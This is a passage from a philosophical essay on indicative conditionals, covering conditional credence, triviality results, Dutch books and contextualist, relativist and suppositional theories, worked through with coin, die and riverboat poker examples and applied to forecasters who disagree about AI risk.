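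Because the messengers are imperfect, Catherine still has a small credence that the coin was flipped, so she can still ask how it landed if it was. Both writers may have reasoned well even if the antecedent is true. In that case, a message failed, and one of the men was unlucky in the evidence he received.

The pooled answer need not be 50%. Suppose Alfred's messages fail only 1% of the time and Bob's still fail 5% of the time. Alfred alone is now 99% confident of tails given a flip, and Bob alone is about 95% confident of heads. Heads with both messengers silent has a probability of 0.25%, and tails with both silent has a probability of 1.25%, so pooling gives tails about 83% given a flip. Tails is more likely because, if there was a flip, one message failed, and Bob's was five times as likely to fail as Alfred's. Averaging the two men's credences in tails would give only about 52%, which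 mostly ignores the greater reliability of Alfred's messenger.

How much the notes count against a flip also depends on how likely the flip was beforehand. If both men again have 5% failure rates but a flip is 99% likely beforehand, each man's conditional credence is still about 95%. After pooling, a flip is still about 83% likely, and the best explanation of the two silences is that a message failed to arrive. Similarly, forecasters who start out nearly sure that there will be no pause would learn from two well-founded but opposed forecasts mainly that somebody's evidence was misleading. The forecasts would give them much less reason to expect a pause.

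### Can any proposition have the right probability?

These calculations used conditional credences and left open what proposition, if any, a conditional expresses. Many people would like it to express one whose probability always equals the conditional credence. Stalnaker's thesis is that conditionals do express such propositions. It goes further than Adams's thesis, which concerns only how acceptable a conditional is. Schwarz points out that Jackson's coins already raise a problem for it. Stalnaker's thesis would make X certain given that the coins match and certainly false given that the second landed tails, but both coins can land tails, in which case both conditions hold.

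David Lewis had proved a more general result in 1976, and a fair die shows how it works. The credence that the die landed on 2, given that it landed on 1, 2 or 3, is 1/3. Suppose some proposition always has the same probability as this conditional credence, even after people learn new things. Anyone who learns that the die landed on 2 must then be certain of the proposition, and anyone who learns that it didn't land on 2 must give the proposition zero credence. The die has a 1/6 chance of landing on 2, so the proposition's probability before anyone learns the result must be 1/6, which contradicts the supposed 1/3. Lewis called such proofs triviality results because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the contradiction is avoided only where at most two incompatible propositions can have positive probability. Lewis's *Probabilities of Conditionals and Conditional Probabilities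 II* (1986) extended the result to people who become more confident in their evidence but never completely certain of it, as is usual for forecasters.

One response is to replace ordinary probability with a different measure. Van Rooij and colleagues describe a three-valued theory in which a conditional has no truth value when its antecedent is false. Schwarz, in *Lewis 1969 on the probability of conditionals*, explains that supporters of this approach measure how likely a conditional is to be true given that it has a truth value. For simple conditionals, this is the conditional credence. The measure breaks the standard rules of probability, so neither Jackson's argument nor Lewis's applies to it. When the coins match and the second landed tails, the conditional about them has no truth value. But the approach has trouble with sentences like "If it rains we'll stay in, and if it doesn't we'll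 go out." One half always has a false antecedent, so if "and" requires both halves to be true, the whole sentence can never be true.

Lewis also acknowledged that his proofs apply only if "if" has the same interpretation whatever a person's credences are. Bacon (2014), in *Stalnaker's Thesis in Context*, develops a theory in which the interpretation varies. He holds that the proposition a conditional expresses depends on the evidence that is salient in the context, which is often the speaker's own. When E is the salient evidence, "if A, C" expresses a proposition written as A →E C. Bacon's thesis is that someone whose total evidence is E should have the same credence in A →E C as in C given A. The thesis does not cover people with other evidence. When a person learns something new, the same words come to express a different proposition, and the thesis then applies to that one.

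He supports this with an example from Edgington. A car drives in a straight line until it runs out of fuel, somewhere between 0 and 100 miles away, and Alice and Bob think every distance equally likely. Alice checks the last 30 miles of road and doesn't find the car. Both consider the sentence "If the car went at least 50 miles it went exactly 60 miles." Bob still has 50 distances of at least 50 miles to consider, so he gives it a probability of 1/50. Alice has only 20, so she gives it 1/20.

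Suppose Alice and Bob were both talking about the proposition that Bob's sentence expresses. Bob thinks it 70% likely that the car went no further than 70 miles. If the proposition were 5% likely in that case, Bob's credence in it would be at least 0.7 × 5%, or 3.5%, but he gave it 2%. So if Bob's answer is right, Alice's credence in his proposition must be below 3%, even though she rightly answers 5% when she considers the sentence herself. Bacon concludes that her answer is about a different proposition.

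We can treat Jackson's coins the same way. Someone who imagines learning that the coins match judges one proposition, and someone who imagines learning that the second landed tails judges another, so each judgement can be correct. Schwarz thinks that the usual replies of this kind don't help, and they do have a drawback, since a single person who compares the two pieces of evidence has to change the subject halfway through without noticing. But Bacon has a strong reply to the suggestion that we should distrust the judgements themselves. When asked how likely a card drawn from an ordinary pack is to be a spade if it is black, nearly everyone answers 1/2. Anyone who rejects that answer should be able to give a better one, and it is hard to think what it would be. Lewis's proof refutes a general theory that predicts the answer, but the answer might be right even though the theory is false.

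On Bacon's view, a listener's credence in B given A can also differ from his credence that "if A, B" would be true if someone else said it. Suppose a fair coin had a 10% chance of being flipped, and Alice will hear about it only if it landed tails. Bob knows all this. His own credence in heads given a flip is 50%. But if Alice hears nothing, she can truly say "if the coin was flipped, it landed heads", and if she hears that it landed tails, she can't. There is only a 5% chance that she will hear of tails, so Bob should be 95% confident that the sentence would be true if Alice said it. (Bacon's text has "tails" here where the argument needs "heads".) Bacon admits that this is hard to test by asking Bob about something Alice has said, because hearing her say it would change his evidence.

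As with the material conditional, the sentence can be very likely true mainly because its antecedent is unlikely. Anyone who wants to know the risk should therefore ask for the conditional credence instead.

The theory requires more facts than one might expect. If there are only six equally likely possibilities for a die, every proposition has a probability that is a multiple of 1/6. But the credence that it landed on 6, given that it did not land on 1, is 1/5, so the conditional could not express any of these propositions. Bacon answers that the six possibilities divide further. Even if the die landed on 1, there is a fact about whether it landed on 5 or on 6 if it landed on one of them, though inspecting the die would not reveal it. Stalnaker would have looked to the most similar possible world for that fact, whereas Bacon compares it to a random choice among the possibilities that the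 evidence leaves open. He proves that his thesis is consistent on this picture, but this does not settle whether anybody should believe in such facts.

### Updating and betting

Bacon keeps conditionalization, the standard rule for learning, under which a person who learns E should adopt their old conditional credences given E. The other option is to change the rule and keep what a conditional expresses fixed. McNamara and Zhang (2024) explore this option using a fair die in *Dutch Books, Indicative Conditionals, and Rational Updating*.

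Suppose a die is rolled, and call 1, 2 and 3 the low numbers. Before you learn anything, your credence that the die landed on an even number is 1/2, and your credence in "If the die landed on a low number, it landed on 2" is 1/3. Then you learn that it landed on an even number. The only even low number is 2, so you become certain of the conditional. But if you had updated by conditionalization, your credence in it could be at most (1/3) / (1/2), or 2/3.

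The usual argument against breaking the rule is that it exposes a person to a Dutch book, a set of bets that each seem acceptable but together guarantee a loss. In this case a bookmaker could arrange the following deals:

- You pay $11 for a ticket worth $25 if the die landed even. You think it is worth $12.50.
- You sell for $10 a ticket worth $30 if the die landed even and the conditional is true. Your credence in both together should be no more than 1/3, so you think the price is fair or better.
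- If you learn that the die landed even, you pay $25 for a ticket worth $30 if the conditional is true. You are now certain that it is.

| Deal | Even, conditional true | Even, conditional false | Odd |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket | +$14 | +$14 | −$11 |
| Second ticket | −$20 | +$10 | +$10 |
| Third ticket | +$5 | −$25 | not offered |
| Total | −$1 | −$1 | −$1 |

McNamara and Zhang question the $25 loss in the middle column. You know from the start that the bookmaker will offer the third ticket only if the die landed even. You may also be certain from the start that if it landed even, then if it landed low, it landed on 2. So you can reasonably be certain that if she offers you the third ticket, you will win. In that case, you should expect the ticket to bring you $5 in the middle column as well, for a total gain of $29, so you no longer face a guaranteed loss.

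They propose that when you learn A, your new credence in B should be your old credence in "if A, B", given A. This rule makes you certain of the conditional about the die, as most people think you should be. They also prove that, on their view of how to value a plan to bet, someone who isn't open to a Dutch book at a single time can avoid one over time only by following this rule.

The middle column is still odd, because you keep the $10 from the second ticket because the conditional is false, yet collect on the third because the same conditional is true. If the die landed on 4, a bookmaker might fairly ask what she should check before paying. On Bacon's view, this happens because learning that the die landed even changes which proposition the words express, so the two tickets are about different propositions.

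This dispute affects bets and credences about conditionals themselves. On most theories of conditionals, the proposed rule gives the same results as conditionalization for sentences that contain no conditionals, such as "the coin landed heads" or "AI caused a catastrophe". So the calculation about Alfred and Bob holds under either rule, and so does the limit on how much two forecasters with a common prior can disagree.

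## Theories on which the two speakers say different things

Bacon let the content of a conditional vary with the evidence so that the conditional would have the right probability. Other philosophers accept this variation because it explains why neither henchman on the riverboat made a mistake. If the content of each henchman's note depends on what he knows, Zack's and Jack's notes can both be true.

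The theories differ on how information affects the content of a conditional and on whose information matters. We can compare them by asking whether the henchmen contradict each other, what the narrator learns from unsigned notes, and whether the content of the words changes when people pool their evidence.

### Stalnaker's nearest worlds

A possible world is a complete way things might be. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 theory, "if A, C" is true when C is true in the nearest world where A is true. The nearest world is the one most like the actual world in the respects that matter. If A is actually true, the nearest such world is the actual one, since no other world is more like the actual world than it is like itself.

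The rule on its own seems to favour Jack. Pete folded with the losing hand, so the most similar world in which he called is presumably one where he held the same cards, made a foolish decision and lost. This is the right result for "if Pete had called, he would have lost", but it makes Zack's note false.

Stalnaker (1975), in *Indicative Conditionals*, added a constraint for indicatives. People in a conversation take some things for granted, and the worlds compatible with all of those things make up the context set. Write f(A, w) for the nearest A-world to w, and S for the context set. The constraint is:

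if w is in S, then f(A, w) is in S, provided that S contains any A-worlds.

Live possibilities therefore count as nearer than excluded ones. Suppose everyone accepts that the murderer used an ice pick, but nobody knows who the murderer was. Then if the butler did it, he used an ice pick, however much he prefers guns. A speaker uses "would" to signal that they are setting some of the accepted facts aside. A detective can sensibly argue that the murderer used an ice pick, that the butler wouldn't have used one if he had done it, and that the murderer was therefore someone else. The argument makes no sense if the second premise is instead "if the butler did it, he didn't use an ice pick".

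Stalnaker wanted to explain why people find this inference compelling: "Either the butler or the gardener did it, so if the butler didn't, the gardener did." If the premise entailed the conclusion, the conditional would be equivalent to the material conditional. "The butler did it, so if he didn't, the gardener did" would then be valid too, which is absurd. On his account, people say "either the butler or the gardener" only when each might be the sole culprit. Once the hearers accept it, the context set contains worlds where only the gardener did it, and none where neither did. The nearest world where the butler didn't do it must come from that set, so the gardener did it there. Anyone who accepts the premise in such a context is committed to the conclusion, even though the premise does not entail it.

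The same reasoning applies to Zack's note. If each henchman's context set consists of the possibilities he leaves open, both sets contain the actual world, in which Pete folded. Zack's set also contains worlds where Pete called and won, but none where he called and lost, so Pete held the better cards in the nearest world where he called. In Jack's set, Pete lost in every world where he called, so he lost in the nearest one. Both notes are true, and they don't contradict each other, because the rule selects a different world for each writer.

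Boylan and Schultheis discuss a general principle of this kind in *Attitudes, Conditionals and Margins for Error*. According to the principle, someone who isn't sure that A is false is sure of "if A, C" exactly when they are sure of the material conditional. They apply it only to what the words express in that person's own context. So it implies that Zack should be sure of what his own note expresses, but it doesn't settle what he should think about the proposition Jack's note expresses.

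Stalnaker's framework does not easily fit the riverboat case. His context set contains what the speaker takes to be common ground with the audience, and the narrator does not share Zack's knowledge of the game. Stalnaker later acknowledged that such conditionals may be too closely tied to their speakers' states of mind to express propositions that could be "separated from the contexts in which they are accepted" (quoted in a 1998 talk handout by the linguist Kai von Fintel, also called *Indicative Conditionals*).

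The narrator can still work out that Pete folded. He doesn't know exactly which proposition "If Pete called, he won" expresses, because he can't tell whose open possibilities it depends on. But on Stalnaker's theory a conditional with a true antecedent and a false consequent is always false, so every proposition the note might express rules out that Pete called and lost. The other note rules out that he called and won, whoever wrote it. This doesn't remove Gibbard's complaint that the narrator doesn't seem to be missing anything, but it does show that he could reach his conclusion even if he were missing something.

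If the henchmen pool their evidence, no world where Pete called remains in the context set, so the constraint no longer restricts which world we use to evaluate the conditional. Stalnaker holds that indicatives are inappropriate in such a context. The henchmen should switch to "would", which lets them consider worlds outside the set, and agree that Pete would have lost.

### What follows from the known facts

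*Conditionals and Indexical Relativism* (Weatherson 2009) sets out a simple version of Weatherson's theory, which does not use nearness. On this version, "if A, C" is true when A, together with the relevant known facts, entails C. Weatherson writes a conditional as C(p, q, X), where p is the antecedent, q the consequent and X the known facts. He restricts the theory to conditionals whose antecedents are still open possibilities.

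Zack knows that Pete knew both hands and would not make a losing call. Add that Pete called, and it follows that he held the better hand and won. Jack knows that Pete held the worse hand. Add that Pete called, and it follows that he lost. So each note is true relative to its writer's knowledge:

| Known facts used | "If Pete called, he won" | "If Pete called, he lost" |
|---|---|---|
| Zack's | true | false |
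| Jack's | false | true |
| Narrator's, before reading | false | false |
| Zack's and Jack's together | true, trivially | true, trivially |

The bottom row is trivial because the two men's combined knowledge rules out Pete's calling, so adding the supposition that he calls produces a contradiction, which entails anything. Since his calling is no longer an open possibility, the row falls outside the cases the theory is meant to cover.

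Weatherson supports the theory with two patterns of reasoning. Someone who knows that all of Kim's students failed can conclude that if Alex was one of Kim's students, Alex failed. And someone who thinks that we might go to the beach, but is certain that we won't swim, must reject "If we go to the beach, we will swim". The material conditional explains the first pattern but not the second, because that sentence, read as a material conditional, is true if we stay at home. On the simple theory, anyone who knows the premise in the first case can truly assert the conclusion, and in the second case, anyone who knows that we won't swim can tell that the conditional is false.

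It matters that X contains knowledge and not just beliefs. In an example from Warmbrod's *Epistemic Conditionals* (1983), Smith knows that Kramer bet on a coin toss. A usually reliable informant tells Smith that the coin landed heads, so Smith says, "If Kramer bet heads, he won." But the informant was lying. The coin landed tails, and Kramer won by betting tails. The material conditional is true, because Kramer didn't bet heads, and Smith has good reason to believe it. Yet Smith seems to have said something false. Warmbrod's explanation is that Smith doesn't know the material conditional, because he inferred it from a falsehood. Requiring knowledge also helps with Edgington's rain dancers, since a false belief about what causes rain isn't knowledge and so cannot make their conditional true.

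Entailment is a demanding standard, though. Von Fintel discusses the sentence "If the coin was tossed ten times, it landed heads at least once". With a fair coin, the conditional credence is 1023/1024. But ten tails is an open possibility, so nothing the speaker knows entails the consequent, and on the simple theory the sentence is false. (His own answer is that in "probably, if A, C" the "if" clause restricts "probably", so no complete conditional is there to have a probability.)

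Forecasters face the same problem. If two people are each 95% confident in opposite conditionals about AI, the simple theory makes both conditionals false relative to what their speakers know. Worse, if there is no pause and AI does cause a catastrophe, the person who predicted this would still have said something false, because nothing she knew at the time entailed it. Weatherson favours an amendment on which a conditional is true whenever its antecedent and consequent are both true, which would make her prediction true. He also describes, but does not favour, a version that requires only that the consequent be probable enough given the antecedent and the known facts. On that version, both forecasters could speak truly before anyone knows what happens.

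### Speaker or assessor

A theory of this kind has to settle whose knowledge X contains. Contextualists usually choose the speaker's. Warmbrod holds that we should judge another person's conditional by that person's knowledge. He imagines a man called Waldo who has checked everyone's alibi and knows that nobody except Oswald shot Kennedy, but isn't certain that anyone shot Kennedy. Waldo accepts "If Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, then no one else did", whereas nearly everyone else thinks that if Oswald did not shoot Kennedy, someone else did.

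Warmbrod argues that if one of these conditionals were objectively correct, learning more should make it clearer which one. But if we pool our knowledge with Waldo's, we learn that Oswald shot Kennedy, and both conditionals become hard to call true or false. On Warmbrod's view, our conditional seemed objective only because so many people share our evidence.

The relevant knowledge can include other people's as well as the speaker's. Von Fintel takes an example from the philosopher Keith DeRose in which Mary's husband may have cancer. The doctors have a test result that the family won't hear until Monday. Mary can say that it's possible he has cancer, since nothing she knows rules it out. She can also say that she doesn't know whether it's possible, because only the doctors know. In the second remark, what is "possible" depends on the doctors' knowledge as well as hers.

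Weatherson used to be a contextualist. His main argument against the view is that people agree with conditionals more easily than it predicts. Suppose Clarke says, "If the doctor didn't do it, the lawyer did." Rebus knows that one of the two did it, but doesn't know what Clarke knows. He can still reply "That's true" or "What she said is true". If Clarke's sentence were about what follows from Clarke's knowledge, Rebus would have no basis for saying so.

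If Clarke, who supports the Edinburgh football club Hibs, says "I like Hibs" and Rebus likes Hibs too, he can reply "I agree". But he can't reply "What she said is true" unless he thinks that she likes Hibs. If she instead says "If the doctor didn't do it, the lawyer did" and Rebus accepts this too, he can give either reply. He couldn't sensibly say that her conditional was not true and then assert the same sentence himself. Contextualism seems to allow this, since the facts he knows might support the conditional when the facts she knows do not.

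A contextualist could try to put Rebus's knowledge into X. If X contains everything that anyone knows, the conditional becomes nearly equivalent to the material conditional, because it will be true whenever somebody knows the corresponding material conditional. If X contains only what Clarke's hearers know, the truth of a conditional depends on the size of its audience, and an omniscient hearer would again make it nearly equivalent to the material conditional. DeRose's flexibility doesn't help much, because Rebus may be a stranger who learns years later what Clarke said.

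Weatherson concludes that X contains the knowledge of whoever is assessing the sentence. This is a form of relativism, since one person may rightly call an utterance true and another rightly call it false. He calls it indexical relativism because the known facts are part of the proposition, so Clarke's words express different propositions relative to different assessors. Other relativists say the words express a single proposition whose truth varies from one assessor to another.

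Weatherson prefers to put the facts into the proposition because of conditionals inside conditionals. "If Pete folded, then if Stone was bluffing, Pete folded and Stone was bluffing" is trivially true. Suppose Pete did fold, but the assessor doesn't know it. Modus ponens seems to let us conclude that if Stone was bluffing, Pete folded and Stone was bluffing. But on the simple theory that conclusion is false for this assessor, who can't infer the fold from the bluff. He answers that the inner "if" includes Pete's folding in its X in the longer sentence but not in the conclusion, so the same words express different propositions in the two places.

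Relativism faces a problem with overheard speech. Suppose A asserts a conditional because of something only A knows, and B hears it only because of an echo. A had no idea what B knew, so it is unclear how A could have been entitled to assert a proposition about B's knowledge. Weatherson replies that when B considers the remark, A's knowledge becomes part of B's X, even if B doesn't know who spoke. This reply suits the unsigned notes well, because the writer's knowledge counts as soon as the narrator considers a note, even if the narrator doesn't know who wrote it.

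But this reply also limits how relative conditionals can be. Anything that follows from some facts still follows when we add more, so if the speaker's knowledge always counts, a conditional that is true relative to that knowledge is true relative to everyone who considers it. An assessor can rightly call it false only if the speaker's own knowledge didn't support it, perhaps because the speaker was guessing. In a real stand-off both speakers have the knowledge they need, so each henchman should count the other's note as true. Pooling adds to X and so changes what the words express, but it can't turn either note from true to false.

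### Do Zack and Jack disagree at all?

Santos (2008) writes in *Context-sensitivity and (Indicative) Conditionals* that stand-offs arguably involve no disagreement, which makes it more credible that "if" works like "I". Zack and Jack fit this description because neither believes anything about the game that the other would deny after hearing the evidence.

The natural objection is that people do disagree about conditionals. Von Fintel quotes David Lewis asking how people could disagree about a conditional, or change their minds about it, if its interpretation varied with the speaker's beliefs. Von Fintel answers with an example from the philosopher Paul Grice. One person says that either X or Y will win an election, and another says that either Y or Z will. Y wins, so both were right. They may still go on arguing, because their predictions rested on incompatible assumptions about the voters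 or the electoral system.

Weatherson is also wary of drawing conclusions from whether two people seem to disagree. If one person says "I like ice cream" and another says "I don't", they disagree in a sense, although neither denies what the other said. He suggests that people may call a stand-off a disagreement because the speakers disagree conditionally, much as we say two people have made a bet even if the bet depends on a condition that is never met.

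The seeming conflict between two conditionals is weak evidence about what they mean. To find out whether two forecasters disagree, we should ask whether one of them holds a belief about AI, companies or governments that the other rejects even after hearing the reasons for it. Neither Zack nor Jack would reject the other's beliefs about the poker game after hearing the reasons for them. Two forecasters may still differ on several beliefs after sharing their reasons, and then they disagree about the world even if contextualism is right and their conditionals are compatible.

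### How a conversation removes possibilities

Williams (2006), in *Conversation and Conditionals*, wants both notes to be true but doesn't think that their content differs. He dislikes the contextualist solution partly because it makes people who argue about conditionals talk past each other. He keeps the nearest-world rule but leaves out excluded worlds altogether, whereas Stalnaker only treats them as further away. On Williams's theory, "if A, C" is true when C is true in all the nearest A-worlds that are still open in the conversation. If no A-worlds are open, every conditional that begins "if A" is trivially true.

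Assertions change which worlds are open. When the narrator accepts "If Pete called, he won", he removes the worlds where Pete called and lost. When he accepts "If Pete called, he lost", he removes the worlds where Pete called and won. Pooling the evidence in this way leaves only worlds where Pete folded, so both notes are true in the same context. Conditional Non-Contradiction fails, but only because the conversation has made the antecedent impossible, in the sense that nobody now leaves it open.

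A conversation can also bring worlds back into consideration. Someone might say, "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did," and then add that if Oswald didn't shoot him and a tabloid is right that space aliens fake celebrities' deaths, nobody did. The two sentences sound fine in that order but odd in reverse. On Williams's account, this is because mentioning the aliens first opens up worlds that everyone had been ignoring. A speaker who then says "If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, someone else did" is asking hearers to rule out worlds where the aliens faked the shooting, without having given them a reason to.

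This explains how the narrator reasons without requiring him to identify either writer. But it ties a conditional's truth too closely to whether the hearers accept it. Once they have removed the worlds where Pete called and lost, "If Pete called, he won" is true in every world that remains. If a henchman invented his note and the narrator believed him, the conditional would be true in that conversation. It could be true even if Pete had in fact called and lost, because the narrator would have wrongly removed the actual world. Williams recognizes the general problem of false presuppositions and considers letting only something like knowledge remove a world.

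The solution also relies on the rule that indicatives are about open possibilities, so it doesn't cover stand-offs involving "would" conditionals, as Williams accepts. Swanson's brothers disagree about which sister would be on the London trip. If they are in a real stand-off, it needs a different explanation.

### Stalnaker's later comparison

Stalnaker later considered whether a conditional has to express a conditional proposition. *Conditional Propositions and Conditional Assertions* (2011) compares two traditions. In one, a speaker who says "if A, C" makes an ordinary assertion of a conditional proposition, which is built out of A, C and perhaps the context. In the other, the speaker makes a special kind of assertion that involves only the propositions A and C.

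On the second approach, Zack asserted that Pete won and Jack asserted that Pete lost, each on the condition that Pete called. Pete didn't call, so neither man asserted anything about who won, and they don't contradict each other. Someone who trusts both can still work out that Pete folded, just as on the three-valued theory. Pooling evidence changes what the henchmen are willing to assert but not the content of the notes, since "Pete called" and "Pete won" express the same propositions whatever anyone knows.

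Stalnaker reprinted the paper in the 2019 collection *Knowledge and Conditionals*. In a review of the book, Cariani finds Stalnaker's case for combining the approaches convincing. On this view, conditionals can express constraints on people's credences, as Edgington says, and still have a systematic semantics. But Cariani is less optimistic than Stalnaker that the semantics will yield truth conditions in the strict sense.

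The book also outlines a way to get from conditionals that depend on a person's information to more objective ones. Stalnaker treats objective notions such as chance as "a kind of projection of epistemic states and policies onto the world". Roughly, we start with features of people's credences, stop attributing them to anyone in particular, and use them to distinguish ways the world might be. He had already applied this idea to conditionals in 1984. The idea would help in a dispute about AI if it showed which features of a forecaster's credences correspond to something in the world, but Cariani thinks parts of it are still too metaphorical to pin down.

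### Inferences and reasons

The central idea of the inferential account, as Crupi and Iacona (2024) describe it, is that a conditional holds when its consequent C can be inferred from its antecedent A or, equivalently, when A provides a reason to accept C. In *Conditionals, Inference, and Evidentiality*, Krzyżanowska, Wenmackers and colleagues distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive inferences from A to C. An abductive inference goes from some evidence to an explanation of it. In what they call contextual conditionals, the inference also uses background premises.

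Jack's note expresses a deduction from Pete's calling and Pete's bad cards. Zack's is naturally read as expressing an abductive inference, since the best explanation of a call by a player who has seen both hands is that he has the better one. The men draw opposite conclusions from different background premises, so both inferences can be good. From each note, the narrator learns that a trustworthy person has a good inference from "Pete called" to an outcome, even if the narrator can't tell what the background premises are.

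The inferentialist account resembles Weatherson's but differs from it in two ways. First, if the narrator knows that the boat is on the Mississippi, then "If Pete called, the boat is on the Mississippi" is true on the simple theory, because the known facts already entail the consequent. An inferentialist can reject the conditional, because Pete's calling is no reason to think the boat is there. Second, inductive and abductive inferences need not be certain, so a forecaster who is 95% confident may still have a good inference behind her conditional.

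Pooling also has a different effect here, because deductions remain valid when new premises are added, but inductive and abductive inferences may not hold up. When Zack learns that Pete held the losing hand, he can no longer explain a call by supposing that Pete had a good hand, so he should give up his conditional. This fits Weirich's prediction about what Zack would do after talking to Jack. It also fits Gibbard's prediction that Zack would not think he had been wrong, because his inference was good given the premises he had.

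The drawback is that two people with different background premises can keep accepting opposite conditionals without either having made a bad inference. If one of the premises is false, the error is in that premise, and a critic has to find it.

### Conditionals with "will"

The case for making content depend on information comes mostly from sentences about the past. Warmbrod thinks conditionals about the future are usually different. He says that "If this pencil is released in mid-air, it will fall" is true whatever anybody knows. He also thinks it is true, even if people have never heard of relativity, that the pencil's mass will grow without limit if its speed approaches that of light. Like Gibbard, he classes such sentences with "would" conditionals.

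Two forecasters who make opposite conditional predictions about AI could both be right merely because they know different things, even if they use the future tense. *Deliberationally Useless Conditionals* (Krzyżanowska, 2018) shows this with a "will" conditional that works differently from the ones about the pencil. Bob sees his friend Charlie getting courteous attention at a Maserati dealership and concludes that Charlie must be well off. He says that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he will have enough money for a five-star hotel. Bob doesn't know that Charlie is short of money, or that the attentive employee is about to become Charlie's son-in-law.

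Bob's sentence is about the future, but he treats buying the car as evidence of wealth, just as Zack treated a call as evidence of good cards. He doesn't think the purchase would pay for the hotel. A friend who had seen Charlie's bank statements might reply that if Charlie buys a Maserati, he won't be able to afford the hotel, because the car will use up what he has left. Bob and his friend use the same antecedent but infer different things from it. The word "will" doesn't show which kind of inference a speaker has in mind, so we can't tell from a forecast's wording whether it is more like Bob's remark or the one about the pencil.

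## Theories on which a conditional expresses a supposition or changes the hearer's information

Contextualists and relativists hold that a conditional expresses a proposition that varies with what somebody knows. Ernest Adams, Allan Gibbard and Dorothy Edgington doubt that such a proposition exists. On their suppositional view, someone who says "if A, C" expresses a judgement about C under the supposition that A, rather than belief in a third proposition built out of A and C.

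### Judging under a supposition

Edgington's *Do Conditionals Have Truth Conditions?* (1986) describes this judgement without exact numbers. A person believes "if A, C" to the extent that she thinks "A and C" is nearly as likely as A. She doesn't need a view about how likely A is. A voter may never have thought about Labour's chances and still be confident that if Labour wins, public spending will rise. Someone deciding whether to have an operation asks what will happen if she has it, and it would be absurd to make her first work out how likely she is to choose it.

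People also use "if" in commands and questions, and Edgington's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses these to support the suppositional view. Suppose a doctor tells a nurse, "If the patient is still alive in the morning, change the dressing," and the nurse smothers the patient. If the doctor had ordered the nurse to make a material conditional true, the nurse would have obeyed. A nearest-world reading also gives the wrong result for "If it rains, take your umbrella". Someone who meant to ignore this advice would count as disobeying it even if the day stayed dry, because in the nearest rainy world he leaves the umbrella at home. It is more natural to say that the speaker gives a conditional command, which lapses if the condition isn't met.

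Conditional commands are only indirect evidence about conditional statements, since "if" might work differently in the two. Edgington argues separately that no proposition could be what a conditional statement expresses.

### Edgington's argument

Suppose that "if A, C" expressed a proposition, X, and that being confident of the conditional meant being confident that X is true. X would then have to meet two conditions to fit Edgington's examples.

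One comes from cases where a person has ruled out "A and not C" but has not ruled out A. You know that John and Mary spent yesterday evening together, but not whether they went to the party. You can be certain that if John went, Mary did, without finding out anything else, such as whether Mary would have gone with him on some other evening.

The other comes from conditionals with unlikely antecedents. Just before an election, a voter tells a pollster that Labour won't win. She also rejects the suggestion that if Labour wins, the next government will dismantle the National Health Service. Her answers are consistent, so a person must be able to find both A and X unlikely.

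No proposition meets both demands:

- If X is true whenever A is false, a voter who is 90% sure that Labour will lose must be at least 90% sure of X. She can't reject it.
- If X is sometimes false when A is false, you can't be certain of X just from knowing that John and Mary were together. They may have stayed away from the party, and X may be false in that case.

(Edgington argues separately that when A is true, X would need to have the same truth value as C.) The material conditional fails the second demand, and every stronger proposition fails the first. Lewis's triviality result leads to the same conclusion by a different proof.

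The argument assumes that X is the same proposition for everyone. Stalnaker can reply that once you know John and Mary were together, "if John went, Mary did" expresses a new proposition, which you can be certain of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't cover people who are only nearly certain. Suppose you think it 50% likely that Ann is at home, 45% likely that only Bob is, and 5% likely that nobody is. You should then be 90% confident that if Ann isn't at home, Bob is. But you haven't ruled anything out, so Stalnaker's constraint gives you no reason to think that Bob is at home in the nearest world where Ann is out.

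Nearness can also give the wrong probability. Someone will pick one of 100 straws without seeing its length. Ninety are 10 cm long, one is 11 cm and nine are 20 cm. The probability that if the straw is over 10 cm, it is under 15 cm is 10%, because only one of the ten longer straws is under 15 cm. But if the person picks a 10 cm straw, the most similar world in which it is longer is presumably one where it is 11 cm, so the conditional would be true for 91 of the 100 straws.

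These examples count against theories that rely on similarity, but not against every theory on which a conditional expresses a proposition that depends on information. Bacon's theory doesn't rely on similarity, and it gives 90% for Ann and Bob and 10% for the straws, but only by changing the proposition whenever the evidence changes. On the suppositional view, a person who learns something takes a new attitude to the same pair of propositions, which is closer to how learning seems to the person doing it.

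### Disagreement without a disputed proposition

The riverboat notes seem to conflict even if they express no propositions for Zack and Jack to disagree about, because no coherent person could hold both men's conditional credences. Her credences that Pete wins and that he loses, given that he calls, must add up to 1, so they can't both be high. The two men's beliefs about the game are still compatible.

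Two people's conditional credences can differ much more than their views of what happened. Suppose two onlookers each think it 98% likely that Pete folded. One is 95% confident that he won if he called, and the other is only 5% confident of this.

| Outcome | First onlooker | Second onlooker |
|---|---|---|
| Pete called and won | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| Pete called and lost | 0.1% | 1.9% |
| Pete folded | 98% | 98% |
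| Pete won, given that he called | 95% | 5% |

They differ by less than two percentage points on each outcome, but by 90 points on the conditional. Two forecasters who both thought a pause nearly certain could likewise agree almost completely about what would happen, yet give opposite advice to someone considering preventing the pause.

### A third value

The suppositional view has trouble explaining why people later call some conditionals true. If it rains and the organisers cancel the match, nearly everyone will agree that "If it rains, the match will be cancelled" was true. The three-valued theory allows for this, because it gives "if A, C" the truth value of C whenever A is true. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti proposed this theory in 1936.

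Égré, Rossi and Sprenger (2022), in *Certain and Uncertain Inference with Indicative Conditionals*, develop the theory further. They take from the philosopher W. V. Quine the idea that a conditional is a conditional affirmation of its consequent. If the antecedent turns out to be false, Quine wrote, it is "as if it had never been made". The theory gives the two notes these values:

| Outcome | "If Pete called, he won" | "If Pete called, he lost" | Both, joined by "and" |
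|---|---|---|---|
| Pete called and won | true | false | false |
| Pete called and lost | false | true | false |
| Pete folded | neither | neither | neither |

Since Pete folded, the bottom row applies, and neither henchman wrote anything false. But the notes conflict, because no outcome makes both true.

Like other supporters of the approach, Égré and colleagues take the probability of a sentence to be the probability that it is true, given that it is true or false. Adams had to assume that people judge conditionals by their conditional credences, whereas on this approach it follows from the truth values and the definition of probability. The conjunction of the two notes has a probability of 0 for anyone who thinks Pete might have called.

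The theory also explains why the narrator's reasoning is good. Égré and colleagues count an inference from premises held with certainty as valid if the conclusion has probability 1 whenever all the premises do. They stipulate that a sentence has probability 1 if it is certain to be neither true nor false. So both notes can have probability 1 only for someone who is certain that Pete didn't call. Oddly, the stipulation also means that the narrator, having worked out that Pete folded, must give probability 1 to each note and to the two together, whereas on Edgington's view he no longer has any conditional credence to report.

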